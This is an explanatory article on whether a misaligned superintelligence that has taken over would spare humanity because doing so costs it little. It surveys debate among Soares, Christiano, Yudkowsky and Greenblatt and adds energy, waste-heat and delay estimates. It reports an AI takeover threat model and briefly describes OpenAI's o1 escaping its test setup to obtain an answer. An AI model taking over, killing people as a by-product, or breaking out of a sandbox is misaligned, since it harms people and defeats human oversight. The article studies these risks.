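# Does the low cost of preserving humanity make a powerful AI likely to preserve it?

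## What is the argument that an AI would spare humanity because it is cheap?

The argument from low cost is that a very powerful AI outside human control would probably let humanity live, because humanity lives on a tiny part of the matter and energy the AI could reach. It is a reply to the fear that such an AI would cause human extinction. Most of the debate has taken place in essays, interviews and long comment threads. Participants have drawn two different arguments from humanity's small use of resources, and one is much weaker than the other.

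A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, including planning and science. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with the leading AI companies' goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect a catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

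An AI is misaligned if its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. An AI is indifferent if it has no preference about whether humans survive, so it would not give up anything to save people or to harm them as an end in itself.

The argument from low cost assumes, for the sake of discussion, that a misaligned AI has taken over, and concerns only what the AI would do next. Whether developers can align such a system and whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity are separate questions. Lawfare counted both among those left open by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

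### Why there would be a conflict over resources

Many people find it hard to see why a machine would harm them. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, attributes the fear to a habit of ascribing human emotions and drives to machines that lack them. The usual reply doesn't rely on emotions, but on the fact that almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy, material and computers, and almost any goal fails if somebody switches the machine off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals call for the same means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise treats it as a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, found 12 speakers who extended this argument to human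 extinction. They argued that the AI gathers resources for its own goals, that most possible goals have no place for humans, and that the AI therefore displaces them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives three reasons why a wholly indifferent AI might kill humanity. Living things hold energy that the AI could burn. It could get far more energy by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that together capture most of its light, but the Earth would then freeze. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a second, and the first would have reason to prevent that early.

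Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Soares's case, replied in a comment on the post that the by-products of rapid industrialization would ruin the climate, and that this more ordinary danger was more important and more plausible than the Dyson swarm. Such an industrial expansion, in which AI-run factories, power plants and space industry grow very fast after a takeover, is now the standard picture of how an indifferent AI would kill people without having to target them.

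### The bare version

The bare version of the argument rests on the size of the solar system alone. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, gave it in an interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). Space has a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, he said, so AIs will emigrate and have very little to do with humans. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated that self-driven AIs would go where most of the physical resources are. In premises:

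1. A superintelligence will want matter and energy.
2. Nearly all the matter and energy within its reach lies away from the Earth.
3. So it has no need of the Earth.
4. An agent leaves alone whatever it has no need of.
5. So a superintelligence will leave the Earth, and the people on it, alone.

Nobody in the debate disputes the astronomy, but "no need of the Earth" can mean two things. It can mean that the AI could do very well without the Earth, which follows from the size of the solar system. It can also mean that the AI would gain nothing by using the Earth, and the argument needs this second claim but hasn't established it. Soares made this point about the energy in living things. An indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it will harvest the biosphere if that yields more energy than it uses, however much the Sun provides.

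Agents also do not always leave alone what they do not need. Schmidhuber granted in the same interview that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they did not know existed.

Timing is also a problem for the bare version of the argument, because a superintelligence would start out on Earth. Bardi accepts this in *The Limits to AIs*, which gives an ecological variant of the argument. In it, AIs and humans first compete for land, and humans risk losing theirs to solar panels. Later, the AIs find better energy in space and leave most of the Earth to people. Humanity's survival then depends on getting through the first phase, when resources in space would do little to help.

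Yudkowsky argued against the bare version in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Leaving a gap in the Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth would deprive the AI of a little energy. An AI that cares about nothing on Earth has no reason to accept even a small loss, just as a billionaire doesn't give a stranger a small sum merely because he can. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this assumes at least one superintelligence wants all the sunlight, rather than being satisfied with a few gigawatts. If every superintelligence were satisfied with that little, the bare version might hold.

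His main reason for doubting that they would be is that companies earn more from AI that works tenaciously on hard problems, and if one company stopped at an easygoing system, another would carry on. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a way into the surrounding test system, started a fresh copy and had it print out the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task but weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite for energy, since a persistent system can still have a goal that it finishes. The assumption is still hard to rule out, because it requires only one superintelligence with such an appetite and the freedom to act on it.

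### The small-motive version

Christiano did not defend the bare version. He complained that Soares had left out the quantities. If sparing humanity costs something like a billionth of an AI's resources or less, as he guessed, then even a tiny preference about humans will outweigh the gain from using them up, and the thing to argue about is whether the AI would have such a preference. Here the premises are different:

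1. The preservation cost, meaning the share of its total resources that an agent gives up by keeping humans alive, would be tiny for a superintelligence.
2. An agent that cares about human survival enough to pay this cost will pay it, unless something stronger gets in the way.
3. A misaligned AI would quite likely care that much.
4. Quite likely, nothing stronger would get in the way.
5. So a misaligned AI would quite likely keep humans alive.

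Let *c* be the value to the AI of whatever it gives up by keeping humans alive, and let *v* be the value it places on their survival. If nothing else bears on the choice, the AI keeps humans alive when *v* is greater than *c*. For an indifferent AI, *v* is zero, so it does not keep them alive if *c* is positive, however small. The bare version of the argument therefore works only if *c* is zero or negative, meaning that using the Earth would bring the AI no net benefit. The small-motive version works even when *c* is positive, provided that *v* is larger.

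When *c* is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on the sign of *v*, which could be negative, so a small *c* alone does not favor preservation. Christiano likewise said that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would dominate. Acting on a slight preference for doing something else with humans, or with the Earth, would take as few resources as acting on a slight preference for keeping humans.

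Yudkowsky posed a dilemma to people who cite the size of the solar system. If the AI does not care about humans, the size will not help them. If it does care, he argued, the solar system need not be large, because a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth could keep everyone alive. This defeats the bare version of the argument, but not the version in which the AI has a small motive to spare humans. The more an AI owns, the smaller the share that humans take up, so a weaker motive might be enough. Whether it would be enough depends on the AI's preferences, specifically on whether its concern for humans grows with its wealth.

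### The debate from 2023 to 2026

In their 2023 exchange, Soares and Christiano were partly addressing different questions. Soares said he had argued only about what a completely indifferent AI would do, not about whether a real AI would be indifferent. He thought it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity, much as people trying to preserve nature might first redesign it to suit their tastes, and he counted that as killing us. He thought that making an AI care a little in the right way was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In a second thread that year, under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking those you help what they want. He argued that people who tried to help a weaker species would try something else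 if they learned that it regarded their help as murder.

Yudkowsky's essay of September 2024 instead answered technology optimists who argued from size alone. The online supplement to his and Soares's book posed the same challenge as a reader's question, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, and answered that there are many negligible expenses and that an AI would need a reason to choose this one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, presented the small-motive version in the most detail in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He wrote that the AI might care a little itself, or that someone else with power might reward it for keeping humans alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reached a related conclusion from self-interest, using a simple economic model in which a greedy superintelligence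 often does better by not taking everything.

The subject reached a wider public in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces that month's alarm largely to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Five days after the resignation, Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, restated the argument in its bare form, asking why a superintelligence that found the Earth a problem would stay there when it had the whole solar system available. He added that so capable a mind could negotiate with people, deter them or isolate itself from them, and would not have to exterminate them. It would have those alternatives, but having them gives it no reason to prefer them to killing, and an indifferent AI would choose whichever option took the fewest resources.

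### Survival and control

The two camps agree on more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Greenblatt says that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Christiano thinks that development at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and Soares took him to have accepted that an indifferent AI would kill humanity. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano finds takeover tolerable. Christiano put the chance that it would kill billions at about one half, and he called handing over control a serious and irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if it killed far fewer.

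Humanity could lose control of its future and still survive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes takeover as this loss of control, a disenfranchisement of all humans. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), thinks humanity will probably survive without control. He expects AIs to keep humanity comfortable on a tiny share of the available resources and never give it more, although about four billion galaxies can be reached from Earth. Nesov grants that even this outcome requires AIs to have at least a slight regard for human welfare.

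Some people think the loss of control matters far more than whether humanity survives. Soares said he had given little thought to whether humanity might end up in an alien zoo, because he was concerned about the fate of the wider universe. Another participant in the thread objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that anyone who tells them they will be needs to be right.

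The argument is strongest for the kinds of survival that people would least want, because those require the least sacrifice from an AI. Greenblatt reckons that an AI would have to give up the most to preserve the Earth as it is, less to keep people alive in shelters while the oceans boil, and the least to keep them only as uploads (digital emulations of their brains). Nesov mentions an option that would require even less, in which the AI lets everyone now living die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

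The small-motive version of the argument depends first on how many resources preserving humanity would actually take, and the figures in the debate so far are mostly quick estimates. It also depends on the size and form of the motive. An AI might set aside a fixed fraction of its resources for humans, however rich it became, keep weighing their preservation against every other use of the same energy, or simply follow a rule against killing. These motives would lead to very different treatment of humans even if preserving them took the same resources. A motive that would be enough in quiet conditions could still be outweighed, for example if a few days' delay meant defeat in a war between AIs, or if a takeover were easier with fewer people alive.

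## How much would it cost a superintelligence to keep humans alive?

The lowest estimate in the debate counts only the energy in people's food. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is about two parts in a million billion of its output. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same 800 gigawatts in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* and agree that it is trivial for anything that can harvest stars.

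That figure excludes the energy needed to grow the food. If lamps and crops together converted 1 percent of the electricity into food energy, growing everyone's food indoors would take 80 terawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. For comparison, *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts humanity's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts.

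The share also depends on when the AI provides for people. Just after a takeover, it would own only the Earth's industry, and 800 gigawatts is 4 percent of the energy that industry uses now. Nearly all the tiny shares cited in the debate are for an AI that has already acquired far more resources, and people would have to survive the years before that.

### Sunlight and the shape of the hole

Keeping the Earth as it is takes far more energy than feeding its people. The Earth intercepts sunlight as a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius (6,370 kilometers). At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d* (150 million kilometers), sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth therefore catches *R*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's light, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. This is about 220,000 times the energy in everyone's food. Yudkowsky, of MIRI, took the same figure from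 OpenAI's o1 model and checked its order of magnitude by hand. The online supplement to his book correctly gives "one part in 2.2 billion" but misprints the percentage as 0.0000045, which is a hundred times too high.

A Dyson swarm might have to give up more sunlight than the Earth uses, because its collectors move. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days, while the Earth takes a year, so different collectors would be in the way of the Earth's light from one hour to the next. A simple remedy is to keep a whole ring of the swarm empty in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the ring would only have to be as wide as the Earth appears from there. Its share of the sphere would be the Earth's radius divided by the Earth's distance from the Sun, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times the Earth's own share of the light.

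But the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole face, in a beam that narrows on the way. At Mercury's distance the beam is still about 860,000 kilometers across. A gap that let all of it through would take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere at any moment, and an empty ring would take up 0.7 percent. For collectors at a distance *r* from the Sun, the ring's share is roughly *s*(1/*r* − 1/*d*) + *R*/*d*, where *s* is the Sun's radius, *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The first term approaches zero only near the Earth's orbit, so the figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ holds only for a swarm built almost as far out as the Earth.

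Collectors in free orbit could not keep the ring empty anyway. Every orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's center, so a tilted orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each lap. The AI could use the pressure of sunlight to hold collectors above and below the plane, or it could turn each collector edge-on as it crossed the sunlight headed for the Earth, which would lose only the light in the moving gap. Most of that light would miss the Earth, and more collectors farther out could catch it. The permanent loss of energy could then fall back toward 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, though the AI would also need extra material and coordination. The book's supplement likewise describes a gap that follows the Earth as physically possible but not easy to set up.

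A real swarm would probably let through much more sunlight than the Earth catches. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) models collectors on random orbits, which catch a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once (τ = 1) would catch only 63 percent, because they often shade one another. The AI would need more than 21 times that area to let through as little light as the Earth catches. The leaked light would not keep humans alive, though, because at τ = 1 the Earth would get only 37 percent of its normal sunlight.

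A swarm also has to give off the energy it collects, mostly as infrared radiation, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains. If a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiated evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Without a gap in the swarm, the Earth would go dark and its plants would die, but the infrared would keep it from freezing, contrary to what Soares expected. With a gap, the Earth would get both the sunlight and the infrared. It reflects about 30 percent of sunlight and very little infrared, so it would absorb roughly 2.4 times as much energy as it does today. According to the supplement, the swarm's radiation would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

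The AI could avoid much of this by building farther out. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that a sphere of solar panels could leave the Earth habitable only if it lay beyond the Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees Celsius. However, catching a given share of the Sun's light at that distance takes about 30 times as much collector area as it does at Mercury's distance.

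Besides sunlight, the AI would forgo the Earth's material. The Earth has about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass, a much larger share than it receives of the Sun's light, and about half of the rock and metal in the inner planets. An AI short of building material might value this more than the sunlight, although the swarm that Peters describes needs silicon equal to only 2 percent of the Earth's mass. The energy in living things is worth much less. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalled an old calculation that put it at about ten days of the sunlight that falls on the same ground. A complete swarm would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

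### Waste heat and the oceans

A complete swarm is a distant danger even if the economy grows very fast. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times humanity's present energy use, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. Heat from industry on Earth would kill people long before then.

Practically all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. When the energy comes from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, the heat adds to what the Earth receives from the Sun, and the planet warms until it radiates as much as it takes in. Balbi and Lingam express the warming as a fraction of the starting temperature *T*₀:

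Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

Here *T*₀ is 288 kelvin (15 °C), *Q* is the waste heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and *S* is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square meter. Today *Q* is about 0.04 watts per square meter, and its effect on the climate is negligible compared with that of greenhouse gases.

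Balbi and Lingam take several disastrous levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6 degrees might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Putting 6 degrees into the equation gives a *Q* of about 20 watts per square meter, which is 500 times today's energy use, or nine doublings. One more doubling would bring the warming to 12 degrees, when heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 degrees, the Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its water. That much warming would take about 4,300 times today's energy use, or 12 doublings.

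The model is very simple. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of the United States and Western Europe, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulation gave between 0.44 and 0.54. The model also ignores changes in the atmosphere, so it probably underestimates the warming. This matters little if growth is exponential, because even a twofold error shifts the date by only one doubling time.

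The length of a doubling is much less certain. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If energy use kept pace, the Earth would pass the first of these thresholds after about nine years and the last after about twelve, while a complete swarm would take 44 years. Covering the ground with solar panels would ease the heat problem, because panels add at most about 30 percent as much heat for the same energy. It would not remove the conflict, since even perfect panels would have to cover the whole planet to supply 13 doublings.

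The book's supplement suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Heating and boiling them would absorb about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry on the Earth using 4,300 times today's energy would take some 1,300 years to give off that much heat, but the Sun gives it off in about ten seconds. So the oceans would be useful to an AI that still did most of its work on the Earth, but of almost no use to one with a swarm.

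An AI that wanted to keep the Earth livable could stop expanding there after eight or nine doublings and continue in space, but it would lose time by doing so.

### The price of delay

Because the universe is expanding, any delay permanently reduces how much the AI can reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of something leaving Earth at the speed of light, and that about three of them become unreachable every year. He rounds the annual loss to one part in five billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A month's delay would therefore lose the AI about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could ever reach, or roughly a quarter of a galaxy. The fraction lost is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

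Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably slow the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, also guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", and thought that people who expect AI to advance as suddenly as MIRI does should say hours or days. He put the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, which on Ord's figures corresponds to delays from five years down to two days.

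Neither of them derived the one-month figure, and it looks short compared with Binder's estimate. If output doubles once a year, giving up one doubling on the Earth could delay the AI by up to a year, unless growth in space made up for it. Suppose the AI stopped at nine doublings when it could have reached twelve, and lost the full three years. That delay is 36 times the guessed month, but the AI would lose only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its long-run resources. Greenblatt would still be right that keeping the Earth intact takes less than a billionth of them.

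He also seems right that delay is the largest part of the loss. Ord puts the starlight within reach at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the sunlight that falls on the Earth is 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. A month's delay would lose the AI a few billion billion times more than that sunlight. Even with the wasteful version of the swarm, the loss comes mainly from delay. If the AI left the whole ring at Mercury's distance empty, never caught the escaping light farther out, and so went without 0.7 percent of its power for ten years, it would fall behind by about a month.

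These figures rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that his limits may not hold if that model is wrong. The figures also assume that the AI expands beyond the solar system. If it never did, the fraction lost would be almost the same, because the Sun has about five billion years left and a year's delay would waste about one five-billionth of its remaining light.

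The other assumption, that the AI is patient, matters much more. An AI that valued each year 5 percent less than the year before would count a month's delay as a 0.4 percent loss, about 250 million times the share of galaxies it would lose by waiting. Greenblatt lists such impatience and races between AIs among the reasons a small motive to keep humans alive might fail.

### An intact Earth, shelters or digital copies

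Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. He gives no separate figure for his third level of preservation, keeping people in shelters. He describes his notes as low-effort, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

To keep the Earth intact, the AI would have to stay within the limits on heat, direct its infrared away from the planet and leave the Earth's matter unused. Moving people into shelters would remove most of these restrictions. The AI could let the oceans boil if it first built closed habitats with their own food, air and cooling. Running them would take little energy (the 80 terawatts for indoor farming is a fair estimate), but they would have to be ready before the heat became deadly, when the AI still had fairly few resources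 and housing eight billion people would be a large project.

The AI could also save far fewer people. Ten thousand people need one megawatt of food energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the Sun's output. An AI that cared only about the survival of the human species could ensure it with almost none of its resources while nearly everyone died. The fact that saving humanity takes so few resources is therefore weaker evidence that any particular person would survive than that the species would.

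A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If uploads needed as much, eight billion of them would draw 160 gigawatts, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output, but nobody knows how efficiently a computer could emulate a brain. Scanning everyone might take more resources than running the copies. Greenblatt's trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, which is very little time to scan eight billion brains, although the AI could do much of the work while its industry was still growing. He counts uploading as survival only if the person would accept it on reflection, so for many people the level that uses the fewest resources might not count as survival.

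### Guarding against a rival

All these figures hold only if people cause no trouble once spared, but Soares warned that they might build a rival superintelligence. To prevent this without killing anyone, the AI would need surveillance that caught every attempt, including those by people working to defeat it. He thought taking humans apart would be much easier, and asked why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

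Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, answered in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. He estimated that they would not use much energy compared with human metabolism, let alone a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that they could also run the human habitat. Even ten police per person using a kilowatt each, far more power than he estimated, would draw 80 terawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, which is still less than a trillionth. Christiano similarly thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans.

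Another commenter pointed out that the AI could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without computers could not build a rival any time soon. This would take few resources, but most people depend on global supply chains for food, so many would die unless the AI fed them.

Shulman's argument is stronger for an established superintelligence. An AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive would compare the resources needed to guard them with its total resources, and the guards would need only a tiny share. Soares instead compared the effort of guarding humans with the effort of killing them, and killing may well take less. His argument is more convincing early on. Those 80 terawatts are four times the power the whole world uses today, so an AI that had only just taken over could not supply such a force, and this is also when a rival would be most dangerous to it.

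The table gives each cost as a share of a stated total. The totals differ greatly in size, so the shares cannot be added together.

| What the AI gives up | Share | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 4 × 10⁻² | Humanity's energy use today | Calculated |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output | Calculated |
| Food grown indoors for eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | The Sun's output | Calculated from an assumed 1 percent efficiency |
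| Sunlight that falls on the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output | Calculated |
| Moving gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's output | Calculated; outer collectors could recover most of it |
| Empty ring in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 7 × 10⁻³ | The Sun's output | Calculated; outer collectors could recover most of it |
| The Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The Sun's mass | Calculated |
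| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Reachable galaxies | Calculated from Ord; the month itself is a guess |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Reachable galaxies | Calculated by Ord; the year itself is a guess |
| An intact Earth | Below 10⁻⁹ | Long-run resources | Guess by Greenblatt |
| People alive in shelters | Between the figures for an intact Earth and for uploads | Long-run resources | Guess by Greenblatt |
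| People kept only as uploads | About 10⁻¹² | Long-run resources | Guess by Greenblatt |
| Guarding against human rivals | Below 10⁻¹² | Resources of an established AI | Guess by Christiano and Shulman |

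## Why is a low price not enough, and how small a motive would do?

Keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but every estimate of that share is above zero. The AI could use those resources for something else, and the value of the best alternative it gives up is the opportunity cost. Taking only a tiny share keeps the opportunity cost low, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to keep humans alive.

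### Bernard Arnault and the forty-one stones

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth. Arnault had about $170 billion, so that share is $77.18. A stranger who asked him for $77.18 because he could easily afford it would probably not get it. Arnault could spend the same sum on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. But Yudkowsky argues that his desire for the cookie would explain nearly all of the purchase and his wealth very little, since people with far less money can also spend $77 on a Lego set.

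In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, though almost anybody could. The number comes from the parable of the "Correct Nest Aliens" in their book, and they joke that some readers will now collect forty-one stones to spite them. Those readers would be acting on a new reason, since stones would be no cheaper than before. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, although it would cost them next to nothing and the ants would gain a great deal.

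They conclude that an AI would not spare the 800 gigawatts that people need unless it valued human survival more than anything else it could do with that power. This is right for some AIs and too strict for others. An AI with the whole output of the Sun would presumably put its first gigawatts into whatever it wanted most and its last ones into something it wanted less. The 800 gigawatts for people would come out of the last ones, so the AI would only have to value human survival more than the least valuable thing it was doing. The stricter test applies if the AI's favorite project could use every available watt, with each additional watt as useful as the one before. Much of the disagreement about small motives is about whether a superintelligence would have a project like that.

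Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault was a bad example because he does give to charity. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. One commenter put his giving at around $100 million, which is 0.06 percent of his $170 billion and would pay for 1.3 million gifts of $77.18.

An earlier version of the argument, on Twitter, addressed this directly with the example of Bill Gates. Gates gives away a lot of money, but for his own purposes, not to any particular stranger who wants some. Rich donors rarely fund a specific thing that someone else has named in advance. If Arnault's $100 million were given out in gifts of $77.18 to people picked at random from the whole world, about one person in 6,200 would get one. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault's entire fortune. If Arnault spent it on random things at $77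 each, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things a person could do with $77.

The obvious reply is that humanity would not be a random recipient. It already lives on the Earth and is asking to keep it, whereas a stranger who asks Arnault for $77 wants a gift. The AI would also have only one Earth to save, while Arnault would go bankrupt if he gave $77 to everyone. One commenter thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. These replies weaken the calculation about random spending, since an AI that expands from the Earth will almost certainly encounter the people on it. But the AI would still have to decide what to do with them. If Arnault would save the aliens, it is presumably because he has some regard for living creatures, so the example assumes the motive in question.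 The difference between taking something and withholding it doesn't change the opportunity cost, and matters only to an agent that has a rule about taking things.

### Could the AI simply have enough?

The calculation changes if the AI runs out of uses for energy. Once its goal is complete, another gigawatt adds nothing to it, so the AI loses nothing by leaving the Earth alone. The argument for preservation would then hold even if the AI had no motive to preserve humanity.

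Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the same online supplement. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling oxygen. The same diver may also want more money or a better world, without limit. If even one want is unlimited, the whole set is, so an AI with many goals could be satisfied only if every one of them were limited. Even a goal that sounds limited may not be. A superintelligence that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use any amount of energy to make more certain that the car was red, and still more to stop anyone from painting it blue.

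Evidence from existing systems doesn't support the claim that an AI would keep seeking more certainty. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* lists this among the unrealistic routes to unlimited goals, because current models stop when a result is good enough and don't seem to reason about reducing their remaining doubt. That is a fair observation about current models, but it is weaker evidence about a system with such vast resources that it could become slightly more certain without giving up anything it valued.

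An easily satisfied AI might also build an AI that is hard to satisfy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant and never work again. Similarly, an agent that accepts any result above some standard will accept the result of building a tireless maximizer, provided that it meets the standard. This shows only that the lazy agent has no objection to building the maximizer, not that it will build one. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that laziness would not last in a superintelligence because they think, more broadly, that a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and then stops.

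Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* takes modest wants more seriously. An AI might, for example, mainly want a high score from whatever grades its work. The paper proposes that developers find out about such wants and satisfy them as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, so that it has less to gain from a takeover. Roughly, such an AI would rebel only if it thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep satisfying its wants. But the proposal is for AIs that humans can still restrain. Redwood Research accepts that satisfying these wants would not be enough once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity, and the argument from low cost is about AIs that powerful.

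Even if an AI's goal takes a limited amount of resources, that amount may be very large, such as a whole galaxy, and the AI would still begin by using the Earth.

Limited goals help the small-motive version of the argument much more. Suppose that spending another billionth of the universe on guarding the red car would make the car safer by one chance in 10³⁰. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an indifferent AI would still take the billionth. But an AI with even a very faint preference for living humans would leave it, because almost anything outweighs so small a gain in safety.

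### Three ways to care a little

Suppose, then, that the AI does care. Let *R* be its total resources, and let *c* now be the share of *R* needed to keep humans alive. For example, suppose *c* is 10⁻⁹, Greenblatt's ceiling for leaving the Earth intact, and *R* is 10 billion galaxies, about half the number Ord counts as reachable. Keeping humans alive then takes *cR*, or ten galaxies.

The simplest case is an AI that values every galaxy equally, however many it already has, and adds a fixed bonus *k* if humans survive. If we measure *k* in galaxies, killing everyone leaves the AI with *R*, and sparing them leaves it with *R* − *cR* + *k*. It spares them only if

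*k* > *cR*

and in the example *k* has to be more than ten galaxies. A galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars, so ten of them hold a trillion, or 125 stars for each person alive. This is a strange thing to call a small motive. Even if the AI kept people only as uploads, at Greenblatt's guess of 10⁻¹², it would have to value every eight people above the best use it could find for a star.

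The more galaxies such an AI can reach, the less willing it is to spare humanity. If its bonus is worth five galaxies, it spares humanity when it can reach 4 billion galaxies and kills everyone when it can reach 6 billion. This is because its largest loss from sparing humanity comes from delay, and a delay loses a fixed fraction of everything within reach. If the loss were a fixed quantity, like the sunlight that falls on the Earth, the number of galaxies within reach would make no difference to the AI's decision.

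A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping people alive. The estimate allows each person 100 times their own weight in matter and assumes that the AI could otherwise turn that matter into extremely dense computers. Keeping one person alive for one second would then displace about 10³⁹ operations, roughly what all existing computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concluded that physical humans would not survive a takeover. Yet at that allowance, all eight billion people would use only about one part in a hundred billion of the Earth's mass. Both figures can be right, and an AI that valued computation without limit would base its decision on the lost computation.

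With budget-share caring, an agent gives a cause a fixed fraction of its resources, however large those resources are. Let *s* be the share the AI sets aside for causes such as human survival, and suppose that it splits this evenly among *N* claimants. Humans get enough if

*s*/*N* ≥ *c*

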